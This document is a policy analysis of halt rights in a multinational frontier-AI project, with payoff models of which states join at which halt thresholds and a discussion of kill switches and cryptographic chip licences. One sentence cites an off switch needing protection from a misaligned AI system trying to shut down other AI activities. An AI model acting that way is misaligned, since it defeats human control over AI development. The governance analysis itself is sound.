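# Unilateral halt rights and which states would join a joint AI project

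## What a halt right is and why it matters to a state deciding whether to join

A joint AI project is an organisation through which several states together fund, govern and carry out the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. A halt right is a member's power to stop the project's work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists building cutting-edge systems among the jobs an international body might take on. More recent proposals go into detail about money, votes and data centres. One is a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) explains that stopping matters so much in these schemes because a project with no serious competitor could pause at a dangerous moment, if only for a few months,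 without being overtaken. Someone must have the authority to order the pause, and governments will care a good deal about who that is before they sign.

As of early December 2026, no joint AI project with halt rights exists. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It combines public computing capacity with private investment in a non-profit laboratory, and private partners have promised an initial 800 million euros over five years, as Libnanews reported in *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The laboratory is meant to work on frontier models so that Europe relies less on American and Chinese suppliers, but it is not due to start operating until the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's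 *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The United States is not a founder, so the seven governments did not need terms that the country with the most advanced AI would accept.

### The terms of the decision

The halt threshold is the number of members, or the share of votes, needed to order a halt. In a project with ten members and one vote each, the threshold is four if any four members together can stop a training run (the long computation that produces a new model). At a threshold of one, every member has a unilateral halt right, so a single government can stop the work without anyone else's agreement. Some organisations weight votes, usually by how much each member pays in or how much it uses the organisation. A member that pays 40 per cent of the budget might then hold 40 per cent of the votes, and the threshold would be a share of votes instead of a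 number of members.

A state's outside option is what it can expect if it stays out of the project. The United States would continue with its own companies in the lead, while New Zealand would buy access to models built by others, on terms they set. The participation condition is that membership must be worth at least as much to a state as its outside option. If a government values membership at 8 and staying out at 10, it will not join, even if the world as a whole would gain if it did.

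Members may order a halt for different reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes an imagined future in which governments find that one AI system has become a major problem, shut down and delete every copy, and treat the episode as a warning of worse to come. A member that stopped a joint project for that kind of reason would be using its right as intended. A member orders a strategic halt to gain an advantage or a concession rather than because of danger. For example, a government might stop a training run and offer to lift the halt in return for a larger share of the chips.

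The other members may be unable to tell whether a government is halting the project out of real concern or using safety as a pretext. Experts disagree about how dangerous a given system is, so a government that wants a pretext can usually find a worried scientist to cite. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty under which states relax limits on AI once harmful incidents become rare, and points out that anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. A member looking for an excuse to halt a joint project could manufacture evidence in the same way.

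### Stopping, refusing consent and leaving

A halt right stops the whole project, and it is easy to confuse with two weaker powers.

A veto is the power to refuse consent to a single decision. A member with a veto can, for example, keep the project from deploying a model (releasing it for use) while research and training continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty between the United States and China, lets either country veto quick decisions made by a technical body. Such a veto preserves the status quo, so vetoing a decision to tighten a restriction would keep the looser rule in force. In a joint project where work continues until somebody stops it, a member that could only veto new decisions could not interrupt a training run already under way.

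If the work itself needs regular approval, members can stop it by withholding their votes. If the ten members vote every three months on whether to continue, and continuing takes *k* votes, then any 11 − *k* members can stop the project. When continuing takes seven votes, for example, four members can stop it. They form a blocking minority, a group too small to pass a decision but large enough to prevent one. If continuing takes all ten votes, each member has a unilateral halt right, even if the treaty never uses the word "halt". A government reading a draft would therefore want to know whether the machines keep running when the members fail to agree.

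The other power weaker than a halt right is the right to leave, which nearly every treaty offers in some form. This right is valuable to a state that fears being held back. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it became free to build the missile defences that the treaty had restricted. But if a state that fears an accident leaves a joint AI project and the others carry on, the dangerous work continues. Ho and colleagues observe that the effects of AI accidents and misuse cross borders, and that states will inevitably feel the consequences of what is developed in other jurisdictions. The departing state also loses its vote and its access to information about the project, and it is unlikely to recover the money it has paid in.

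There are exceptions. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Finke includes in a survey of comparable agreements, any signatory could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, and Japan eventually did. A joint project could have a similar clause that dissolves it when one member leaves. This would amount to a delayed unilateral halt right, provided the former members did not resume the work at home. A state can also harm the project by leaving if the project depends on something only that state can supply. Forethought counts the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as essential to the semiconductor supply chain, and lists withholding chipmaking equipment among the threats such countries could make. Withholding equipment would still work slowly, because chips already installed would keep running, and most cautious states have nothing comparable to withhold.

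### A vote or a switch

A halt right can be legal or physical. A legal right is a vote or notice that obliges the project to stop. Suppose the largest data centre is in Texas and seven of the ten members vote for a halt. The vote takes effect only if the people running the machines obey it. If the US government tells them to carry on, the other members have a sound legal complaint but little power to enforce the halt.

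It is unclear how much the complaint would achieve. Finke considers a similar problem, in which great powers have agreed to limit AI but cannot physically stop one another. In this analysis, only minor material factors would bind them, and they would comply mainly because a breach would damage their reputation. Reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep gaining from trade with the others, and Finke calls it uncertain whether a state with advanced AI would still gain much from trade with states that have none. A small member's legal right may therefore lose force just when the project succeeds, because the host country would then need its partners least.

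A physical right acts directly on the machines, through either a switch that cuts them off or a signal they need to keep running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one possible signal, a licence in the form of a cryptographic key that unlocks a chip for a set amount of computation. Once the chip has done that much, the licence expires, and the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains a new one. If every member had to contribute to each new licence, any of them could halt the project by withholding its contribution. This has an advantage over a switch, which whoever controls the building could disconnect before a crisis.

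A weak state may trust only a physical halt right, such as a kill switch. If a great power ignored a vote to halt, the weak state could not sanction or outspend it, but could still use the switch. For this reason, Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" proposal would give the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches in the data centres, to guard against American defection.

Physical halt rights also have drawbacks, including bluntness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that can verify or enforce agreed rules, finds that the simplest form of mutual veto would let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI computing power. A veto limited to frontier training runs would be more useful but harder to build. A state able to make its own chips could also escape the veto by gradually replacing the restricted ones,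 although the others would have some time to react. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open problems how to secure an "off switch" for AI against hackers, officials acting without authority, and a misaligned AI system trying to shut down other AI activities.

The two kinds of right can also set different thresholds in the same project. If the treaty requires four votes for a halt but each of the ten members holds a working switch, any single member can halt the project without the votes. A government deciding whether to join would be wise to plan for a halt by one member.

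### Three kinds of state

The leading power is the state with the most advanced AI and the best prospects alone. At present that is the United States, whose models Finke puts about seven months ahead of China's. Because it can do well alone, it needs a strong reason to join, and each halt right held by another state makes membership less attractive. A halt hurts the leader more than the others, since it has the most to lose from standing still. It has most cause to fear a strategic halt, and supporters of mutual vetoes sometimes acknowledge that such bargaining is part of the purpose. The study of hardware guarantees expects vetoes to give lagging states leverage to press the leaders to slow down or share technology, though it does not expect states to use them regularly. A lagging government will see this as insurance, while officials in Washington could fairly call it a standing invitation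 to blackmail. The same study predicts that leading states would much prefer to promise not to threaten anyone's security and otherwise keep developing. That is the judgement of researchers, not the stated position of any government, but it follows from the leader's incentives.

A cautious state gives great weight to AI accidents or to being overruled, and has little frontier AI of its own. Such governments exist. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Their appeal concerned oversight rather than joint development, so it shows that they are worried about AI but not that they would help build it. A cautious state loses little advantage from a halt, which may prevent a disaster. Membership is therefore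 safer for it when the halt threshold is low, because a high threshold leaves it exposed to the judgement of larger members.

Some cautious states might join without a halt right. Forethought argues that countries outside an American effort to build AGI (AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can) would have comparatively little control over it or share in its benefits, and at worst would risk "total disempowerment". A government that believed this might join on almost any terms. The halt right changes the decision only of a state that would otherwise stay out, perhaps because it does not want to give money and legitimacy to work it considers reckless. Much of the case for low thresholds depends on how many such states there are, which is an open question.

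The leading power's rival, at present China, has reason both to want a halt right and to fear the United States having one. Its own right would let it hold back the leader at a critical moment or extract a share of the technology. But if members must give up frontier training outside the project, as Forethought's plan requires, an American halt would stop that training for everyone, and a rival that is behind but gaining would stay behind. The leader might also stop the joint work and secretly continue at home. Whether the rival would accept a halt right for every member depends on how fast it thinks it is catching up and whether it could detect cheating.

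A low halt threshold tends to bring cautious states in and keep the leading power out, and a high threshold tends to do the reverse. Evidence on the strength of these effects comes from models of the decision to join, game theory about AI rivalry, written designs, the history of nuclear cooperation and of jointly owned technology, statistical studies and experiments on treaties and voting, and the words and conduct of governments. All of it is indirect, because no government has yet had to accept or refuse a halt right in a working AI project. Models can show which way a threshold pushes, but they rest on assumptions about how much each state fears an accident. The written designs come from researchers, who don't have to get them ratified. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that took about 20 hours, reports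 that unanimity makes it easier to get states to join and that weighted voting makes it easier to get powerful ones. But that pattern comes largely from theory, and the organisations reviewed include development banks, trade bodies and a fusion experiment, where a few months' delay would not threaten any member's security. Government statements come closest to the real choice, but so far they have mostly been about overseeing AI, not building it together.

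## How the halt threshold decides who joins: a worked model and the theory behind it

A small payoff model illustrates where a workable halt threshold might lie and what could eliminate it. Its units are arbitrary and its numbers don't represent any real government, so the useful part is how the results change when an input changes.

Suppose the project works in stages, each one a large training run, and the members check every stage for danger. A state values membership at

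*U* = *b* − *p*(1 − *q*)*D* − (1 − *p*)*f·c*

where *b* is the benefit of taking part, *p* the chance that a stage is dangerous, and *D* the damage if a dangerous stage runs to the end. The members halt a dangerous stage with chance *q* and a sound one with chance *f*, and *c* is the cost of a needless halt. The state joins if *U* is at least as large as its outside option, *O*.

### Ten members making honest mistakes

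Suppose the project has ten members and one stage in five is dangerous, so *p* is 0.2. Each member independently decides whether to call for a halt, with probability 0.5 if the stage is dangerous and 0.05 if it is sound. At a threshold of 1, a dangerous stage goes ahead only if all ten members miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A sound stage goes ahead only if no member raises a false alarm, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, so the project would halt about two sound stages in five.

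The leading power gains a lot from the project (*b* = 40), but it also has good prospects alone (*O* = 25) and loses a lot from a needless halt (*c* = 60). The cautious state gains less (*b* = 10), has poor prospects alone (*O* = 5) and loses little from a needless halt (*c* = 5). Each would suffer damage of 100 from an accident.

| Halt threshold | *q* | *f* | Leader's *U* (joins at 25) | Cautious state's *U* (joins at 5) | Who joins |
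|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.401 | 20.7 | 8.4 | Cautious state only |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.086 | 35.7 | 9.4 | Both |
| 3 | 0.945 | 0.012 | 38.4 | 8.9 | Both |
| 4 | 0.828 | 0.001 | 36.5 | 6.6 | Both |
| 5 | 0.623 | about 0 | 32.5 | 2.5 | Leader only |

At a threshold of 1 the leader stays out, because needless halts would remove 19 of its 40 units of benefit. It joins at 2, where needless halts fall from 40 to 9 per cent of sound stages because two members seldom make the same mistake at the same stage. The chance of catching a danger drops by only one percentage point. At 5 the cautious state leaves, because a dangerous stage now has more than a one-in-three chance of going ahead.

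The cautious state also does slightly better at a threshold of 2 than at 1, because needless halts reduce its payoff and, with nine other members watching, being able to act alone makes it almost no safer. The leader does best at 3. At 7 its payoff would fall to 23.4 and it would stay out, because it too would suffer from an accident. That result depends on giving both states the same *D*. A leader that dismissed the danger would always prefer a higher threshold.

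The leader's decision not to join under a unilateral right is also fairly close. If each member's chance of raising a false alarm were 0.03 instead of 0.05, the leader would value membership at about 27 and would join at a threshold of 1. It would also join if it lost 45 instead of 60 from a needless halt, for instance because halts lapsed sooner unless other members renewed them. Better shared testing or a time limit on halts might therefore partly substitute for a higher threshold, though a halt that lapsed too soon would not protect anyone.

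### A rival and its friends

The model so far assumes that members make only honest mistakes. Now suppose one of the ten is a rival that orders strategic halts at sound stages with probability 0.3. At a threshold of 1, the leader's payoff falls to about 13. At a threshold of 2, it is still about 32, well above the outside option, because the rival can stop a sound stage only if another member mistakenly orders a halt at the same stage.

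If the rival has an ally that halts sound stages exactly when the rival does, the leader's payoff at a threshold of 2 drops to about 23.5, and the leader leaves. At a threshold of 3, its payoff is back to about 34, and it rejoins. Larger blocs have the same effect at higher thresholds. Three members acting together drive the leader out at 3 but not at 4, where it gets about 32. Four acting together drive it out at 4. The leader would rejoin at 5, but the cautious state is no longer a member at that threshold.

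| Members that halt strategically together | Thresholds the leader accepts, up to 5 | Thresholds both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 |
| 2 | 3 to 5 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 4 only |
| 4 | 5 only | None |

Whether the hostile bloc can reach the halt threshold by itself matters much more to the leader than whether the right is unilateral. Under a unilateral right, one state is enough to reach the threshold. A rule requiring two votes gives the leader little protection against a rival with one dependable ally.

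Before signing, the leader would have to guess how large that bloc would be over the coming decades. Counting formal alliances would not be enough, because a rival could later offer a small member a loan or a trade deal in return for its vote. The leader's allies could not block a halt, because four votes are enough to order one even if the other six members want to carry on. Washington could fill half the seats with close allies and still face a bloc of four in the other half.

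The bloc also has to halt fairly often to drive the leader away. If two states act together at a threshold of 2, the leader would stay as long as they halted fewer than about 27 per cent of sound stages. But no rival can promise in advance that it will use its halt right rarely.

### When no threshold works

The range of acceptable thresholds would most obviously disappear if the leader could do better on its own. The leader's payoff from joining peaks at 38.4, so it would refuse every threshold if its outside option were worth 39. If its outside option were worth 37, it would accept only a threshold of 3.

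Reluctant partners have a similar effect. Suppose the cautious state still has a 0.5 chance of spotting danger, but each of the other nine members has only a 0.2 chance of calling for a halt when there is danger, perhaps because they are enjoying the benefits. The cautious state then values membership at about 7 under a unilateral right and at about 4 with a threshold of 2. It will join only with the unilateral right, which the leader still refuses. States that want a unilateral right usually want it because they doubt that others would call a halt, so this case may be closer to how they see their position than the first table, where every member is equally alert.

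Fear of an accident also removes the range, but only if it is extreme. The cautious state would insist on a threshold of 1 only if it put the damage above roughly 2,170, more than twenty times the figure in the table. Some governments might put it that high if they thought human extinction possible. The loss from needless halts matters less than one might expect, as long as members judge independently and nobody is hostile. Even at a loss of 200, the leader would join at a threshold of 2.

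The assumption that members judge independently is generous, because most would get their information from the same engineers, many of them employed by the leader. If all ten followed the same report, they would halt together or not at all, and the threshold would make no difference. They would halt dangerous stages half the time, the leader would join, and the cautious state would stay out. If they followed a common report at only half of all stages, the cautious state's best payoff would still be about 4.6, just short of what it needs to join. A cautious state therefore has reason to bargain for its own inspectors and tests as well as a vote.

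The formula also leaves out side payments. At a threshold of 5, each cautious state falls 2.5 short of joining and the leader has 7.5 to spare, so if the units were money, the leader could pay two such states to join, but not three. Cautious states could also pay the leader. At a threshold of 1, the leader is 4.3 short and each cautious state has 3.4 to spare, so two of them together could pay the leader enough to accept a unilateral halt right.

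Such bargains may fail even when everyone could gain. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, study negotiators who can declare beforehand that they will reject any offer below some minimum. When agreement must be unanimous, an inefficient outcome is always possible, but an efficient one is possible only if the group is small enough and the declarations are likely enough to bind. A member with a unilateral halt right could make the same kind of declaration during a training run.

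Finally, the formula assigns the same loss to a needless halt whenever it occurs. Models that include the timing of a pause between two powers represent this loss in more detail.

### Vetoes as insurance

Political scientists have asked for decades why states give up vetoes in some organisations and keep them in others. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) proposes sixteen conjectures about how governments design organisations to serve their own ends. Three concern control over decisions: each member has less control as membership grows, states that contribute more get more control, and members get more power to block outcomes they dislike when there is more uncertainty about "the state of the world", meaning the consequences of what states and institutions do.

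The last conjecture rests on the article's assumption that governments are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average value. A veto protects each government against surprises, and a supermajority rule protects groups large enough to block a decision together. Frontier AI seems an obvious case for such protection because experts disagree about what the next system will do. The payoff formula uses only averages, so it probably understates how much a cautious government would want this protection.

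The conjecture about numbers fits the model well. With the original error rates, the leader accepts a unilateral right in a project of seven members, where its payoff is about 25.4, but refuses one in a project of eight, where its payoff is about 23.8. The payoff falls because each extra holder of the right is another source of false alarms. A government that badly wanted a unilateral right might do better to argue for a small project than for a weaker leader.

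The model supports the conjecture about uncertainty for the cautious state but not for the leader. Suppose the science is less certain, so that each member spots danger with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5 and raises false alarms with probability 0.15 instead of 0.05. The cautious state now insists on a threshold of 1 or 2, as the conjecture predicts. But the leader refuses every threshold, because poorer judgement produces both more needless halts and more missed dangers. Its best payoff is 24.6, at a threshold of 4. Uncertainty thus makes cautious states want more control and makes that control more worrying to the leader. Koremenos and colleagues do not settle which effect is stronger, because they consider one cause at a time and do not derive their claims formally, which is why they call them conjectures. Statistical tests on treaty data bear on how often the pattern holds in practice.

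The same article discusses another kind of uncertainty that fits strategic halts better, because states may be unsure what their partners really want. When European governments restricted American beef from cattle treated with hormones, it was hard to know whether they were protecting consumers' health or farmers' profits. A halt right in a joint AI project would cause the same argument, with far more at stake. To deal with this uncertainty, Koremenos and colleagues look to membership rules rather than voting rules. An organisation can demand burdensome concessions from applicants, in the hope that only those who share its aims will accept. A joint project could require new members to open their own laboratories to inspection first. That might keep the hostile bloc small enough for a low threshold, though a determined rival could decide that the power to halt the project was worth the inspections.

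The project could also charge states for halts. In the same collection of studies, Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner model escape clauses, which let a state suspend an obligation under pressure, and argue that governments will invoke them cynically unless doing so costs something. Suppose a charge led the rival and its ally to halt 10 per cent of sound stages instead of 30. At a threshold of 2, the leader's payoff would rise from 23.5 to about 32.5. But a charge would also discourage honest halts, and a flat fee would discourage a small cautious state far more than a rich rival. A charge that rose with national income, or a refund when an inquiry found the danger real, would be fairer, though the refund would require an inquiry that everyone trusted.

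### Rules that nobody has to enforce

Koremenos and colleagues explain vetoes mainly by the wish for protection. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, give another reason: no one can make a sovereign state obey a vote it has lost.

In their basic model a group of states repeatedly decides whether to take some joint action, which works only if all of them take part. Each state gets the same benefit *B* if the action succeeds. Taking part is cheap for some states and expensive for others, and each knows only its own cost. If everyone could be certain of obedience, the best rule would nearly always be some kind of majority, because the gains of the willing would outweigh the losses of the rest. Without that certainty, an outvoted state obeys only if

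θ − *B* ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × *V*

Here θ is the state's high cost of taking part, so the left side is what it saves by refusing. *V* is the average value of one future decision to a member, and the discount factor δ is the weight a government gives to the next decision compared with the present one. The right side is the value of all future cooperation, which the state would lose by refusing.

Suppose there are ten states, *B* is 1, and taking part costs a willing state 0.5 and an unwilling one 2. If obedience were guaranteed, the best rule would require seven votes out of ten. If each state is willing four times in five, that rule is worth about 0.22 per decision to a member, while an outvoted state would save 1 by refusing. An outvoted state therefore obeys only if δ is at least about 0.82. Below that level, the seven-vote rule fails, and requiring eight or nine votes would not help, because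 it does not reduce what an outvoted state saves by refusing. The group would need unanimity, under which no state is ever outvoted and so no decision has to be enforced.

If a joint AI project needs unanimity to continue its work, each member has a unilateral halt right. In Maggi and Morelli's model, δ reflects how patient members are, how stable their governments are and how often the organisation makes decisions. A project heading for one or two decisive training runs would be low on all three, so its δ would be low. A government that expects the next decision to settle everything has little future cooperation to lose, so the model would seem to favour a unilateral halt right for such a project.

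But the argument holds only if the action needs every member. A leader with its own chips and engineers can carry on without the objectors. In an extension of the model where some members can act without the rest, the best self-enforcing arrangement among impatient states is a "coalition of the willing", in which those who vote yes go ahead and the others stand aside. This gives a cautious state no right to halt the project. It would also be worse off than in the model, where states that stand aside suffer no harm, because an AI accident would cross borders. The original result would apply only if each member supplied something essential to the project. A share of the cryptographic licence that keeps the chips running would qualify, as long as the leader had no unrestricted chips.

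The model also helps identify which decisions should carry the right. Refusal is most tempting when a lot is at stake, so for middling values of δ the best arrangement is unanimity on sensitive matters and majority rule on technical ones. The European Union decides foreign policy and the admission of new members unanimously and most other things by majority. A joint project might likewise give each member a halt right over the largest training runs and leave the choice of contractors to a majority vote. This would protect a cautious state where it most wants protection, but the largest runs are also the ones the leader would least like to see stopped.

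States that tend to have similar preferences can manage with majority rule more easily, because their organisation is worth more to them and they have more to lose by breaking it. Forethought, summarising work by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, similarly reports that more homogeneous groups are expected to use less demanding voting rules. Shared preferences are different from shared judgement, however. Ten allies who want the same outcome may readily accept majority decisions and still all believe the same mistaken safety report.

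Payments can also help sustain majority rule by compensating outvoted states. But a state may refuse to pay, and a state that favours the action may vote against it to get the compensation. In a joint AI project, a member could oppose a training run it privately supported, then offer to reconsider in exchange for a share of the chips.

If δ is in a middle range and the organisation can grow, Maggi and Morelli find that it may start with unanimity and later change to majority rule, but never the reverse. The European Union made this change in several policy areas, and the International Standards Organization made it in the 1970s. A joint project might therefore begin with unilateral halt rights and raise the threshold as membership became more valuable. Cautious states would expect this and might ask for a veto over any change in the threshold, or for the right to leave freely. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild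 and Huysmans describe that right as insurance for weak states against later policy changes, though leaving would not stop the work.

All of this assumes that states are alike when they write the rules. In a 2003 draft of the article, Maggi and Morelli suggest that if some states are more powerful, the best rule might in some conditions give a veto to them alone. Powerful states have less to lose if an organisation breaks up, so the others cannot punish them as hard. Maggi and Morelli call this only an initial intuition. It agrees with the conjecture of Koremenos and colleagues that large contributors get more control, for which the permanent seats on the UN Security Council are the standard example. Both ideas would give the halt right to the leading power, even though it needs that right least.

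### Buying consent or going ahead without it

A leading power may give weaker states a hold over it to win their lasting consent. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) argues that the winners of major wars could dominate other states, withdraw, or turn their temporary advantage into an order that others would accept. To build such an order, they had to calm weaker states' fears of being dominated or abandoned, and from 1815 onwards they did so increasingly through institutions that limited their own freedom. The United States accepted such limits after 1945, when it was far stronger than any other state and helped to found the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods financial institutions.

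In the payoff model, consent of this kind would add to the leader's benefit. If all ten members were honest, four or five extra units would be enough for the leader to accept a threshold of 1. If the members included a rival that halted 30 per cent of sound stages, the leader would need about 12. So the argument is fairly convincing for a project among allies and much weaker for one that includes China.

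The leading states in Ikenberry's account also traded short-term gains for a lasting, favourable order. A government that expects its lead in AI to shrink might make that trade, but one that expects AI research to speed itself up and widen the lead might wait and dictate terms later. Ikenberry notes that even in 1945 the United States tried to tie other states in while leaving itself as free as it could. The institutions he describes did not let a small ally shut down American weapons laboratories.

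Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the World*, doubts that strong states need to offer others anything for their consent. He argues that a state may join an organisation that leaves it worse off than before because the organisation's beneficiaries can go ahead without it. He calls this "go-it-alone power" and finds it in European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Once some states act, the rest can no longer keep the old situation, and they must choose between joining on poor terms and being left out.

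The weakest assumption in the payoff model is that each state's outside option stays fixed. At a threshold of 5, the cautious state gets 2.5 from membership and stays out because it expects 5 elsewhere. If the project went ahead regardless, and being left out was worth only 2, it would join. The case for joining is stronger if the danger crosses borders. With nine members left and a threshold of 5, the members would halt a dangerous stage only half the time, and the outsider would face expected damage of 10 without having a vote. Joining would cut that damage to about 7.5 and bring some benefit as well. A cautious state that expects the project to go ahead anyway should therefore accept almost any threshold. It can hold out for a better one only if its refusal would stop the project, delay it or deprive it of valuable legitimacy.

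The same reasoning can work against the leader. If the other nine could form a serious rival project, and this lowered the leader's outside option from 25 to 20, the leader would accept even a unilateral halt right, because joining on those terms is worth 20.7 to it. No such project looks likely soon, but chipmaking countries acting together would have more influence on the leader's decision than any number of cautious states asking separately.

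Gruber's theory implies that a leading power need not offer a halt right, since cautious states will join anyway. Ikenberry's implies that a project built this way would be resented and fragile, and that a far-sighted leader would make concessions to avoid that. Rosecrance's review of Gruber's book, *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praises its account of why states join but disputes its explanation of why they have stopped forming coalitions against the strong. That gap matters for a joint AI project because states that join under duress may use their membership to look for ways to slow the leader down. A leader that used go-it-alone power to get them to join could create the hostile bloc it feared.

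### Control outside the written rules

The leader can appear to accept a low threshold without being bound by it. Stone (2011), in *Controlling Institutions*, argues that international organisations run on formal rules that give weaker states a real share of power, and informal rules that let the strongest members intervene when something important to them is at stake, which keeps them in the organisation. His main case is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Its executive board is weak and its management strong, and in his account this preserves an informal channel through which the United States can control the organisation.

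With a halt right, this would mean that the treaty lets any member stop the work, but the leader expects to talk, pay or threaten its way past most halts. Suppose that, in the payoff model with a threshold of 1, the leader overrides some of the halts it disagrees with. Its judgement is no better than anyone else's, so some of the halts it overrides will be justified. The leader has to override at least 62 per cent of the halts it disagrees with to make membership worth 25, but the cautious state will accept no more than 39 per cent. No override rate satisfies both, so the arrangement holds only while the cautious state underestimates how often the leader will override its halts.

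Stone sees a limit of this kind in practice, because powerful states that overuse their informal privileges destroy the legitimacy that made the organisation useful to them. He thinks the IMF lost much of its standing in the developing world by leaning too far towards American preferences. But an organisation that resists a powerful state too firmly risks being marginalised, as the UN Security Council was by the United States when the Council failed to support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq. The IMF can survive an occasional exception for an important borrower, but a joint AI project might face only one or two halts in its lifetime. If the first were overridden, every cautious member would learn that its own halt right was worth little.

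Stone and Ikenberry disagree about whether a strong state can bind itself. Ikenberry thinks institutions can hold democracies, at least, to their commitments. Stone thinks a state with attractive alternatives cannot commit itself to rules that hurt it when it cares intensely about the outcome. A halt in the middle of a decisive training run would be an extreme case of this, so Stone's view seems the safer one for a cautious government to plan on. Such a government would ask for a physical switch as well as a legal right to halt. A leading state that had agreed to the legal right because it expected to get around it would then have good reason to refuse the switch.

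## What models of AI rivalry say a halt would cost the leader

Every member of a joint AI project loses some progress during a halt, but only the leading power can also lose its lead. A rival outside the project keeps working, and a rival inside may secretly do the same at home. The leader's loss is fixed in the payoff model, but in models of AI rivalry it depends on how long the halt lasts, how fast the rival works and, most of all, whether the rival has to stop too.

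### A rival outside the project

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a leader could stand still before a follower overtook it. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month, so it helps a lot when the follower is far behind and fades as the follower closes in. If the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, it catches a halted leader after

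*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *r*

months. Here *r* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fits the model to them. The fit implies that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. Nobody has measured that share, and it changes a lot with the assumed lead. At a steady research speed, the share would be 94 per cent for a follower four months behind and 58 per cent for one eight months behind.

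The 12-month figure understates how much of its lead the leader would lose in a long halt. Diffusion is fastest at the start, so under the formula the leader would lose about 16 per cent of its capability lead in the first month and half of it in under four months. A halt of two or three weeks to check a worrying test result would use up fairly little of the lead, but a halt of half a year would use up most of it.

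However, a leader that falls behind for a while can still win. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader stops for 36 months while the follower carries on and passes it. Less than four months after restarting, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Once in front, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research is slow. How much a halt harms the leader therefore depends partly on whether a rival could do something decisive with a temporary lead, such as disabling the leader's defences.

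The leader could slow down instead of stopping. Gan estimates that it would never fall behind if it kept about 0.86 per cent of its computing power on capability research, though its lead would shrink almost to nothing. If it kept 5 per cent on that research, the follower would always need at least four and a half months to catch up if the leader then stopped. A leader bargaining over halt rights might therefore accept a right to slow the project more readily than a right to stop it.

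### How large the American lead is

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months, according to the research group Epoch AI. In November 2026, Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the gap may reach nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15.

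Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap in model performance "has effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, as quoted in Business Today (2026). This conflicts less with Epoch AI's finding than it appears to, because Stanford compared scores on a given date, while Epoch AI measured how long Chinese companies took to reach the same level. A small difference in scores can take months to close.

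The American lead in computing power is much larger. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

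Even so, China looks stronger than Gan's follower, whose own research matches what the leader could do with just 1.7 per cent of its computing power. China has about one-seventh of the American total. Gan also considers followers that are still six months behind but have more computing power. A follower with one-seventh of the leader's computing power would fall between two of those cases and catch a halted leader in about eight months instead of 12. The estimate is rough, because many companies share China's chips and an unknown part of the capacity serves customers, but it suggests that Washington should not count on a full year.

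### What a month is worth

Research at the American company Anthropic also appears to have sped up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the company's research for 11 weeks. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the figure closely.

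Suppose the leader used to make one unit of progress a month, like its rival, and now makes two. If it halts for a month while the rival continues, its lead shrinks by one unit instead of growing by one. That leaves its lead two units smaller than it would have been, whereas the same halt would once have left it one unit smaller. But the faster leader would regain its original lead a month after restarting. If the rival has doubled its pace too, a month's halt still reduces the lead by two units, and the leader never regains them. So it matters a good deal whether the acceleration at Anthropic is spreading to Chinese companies.

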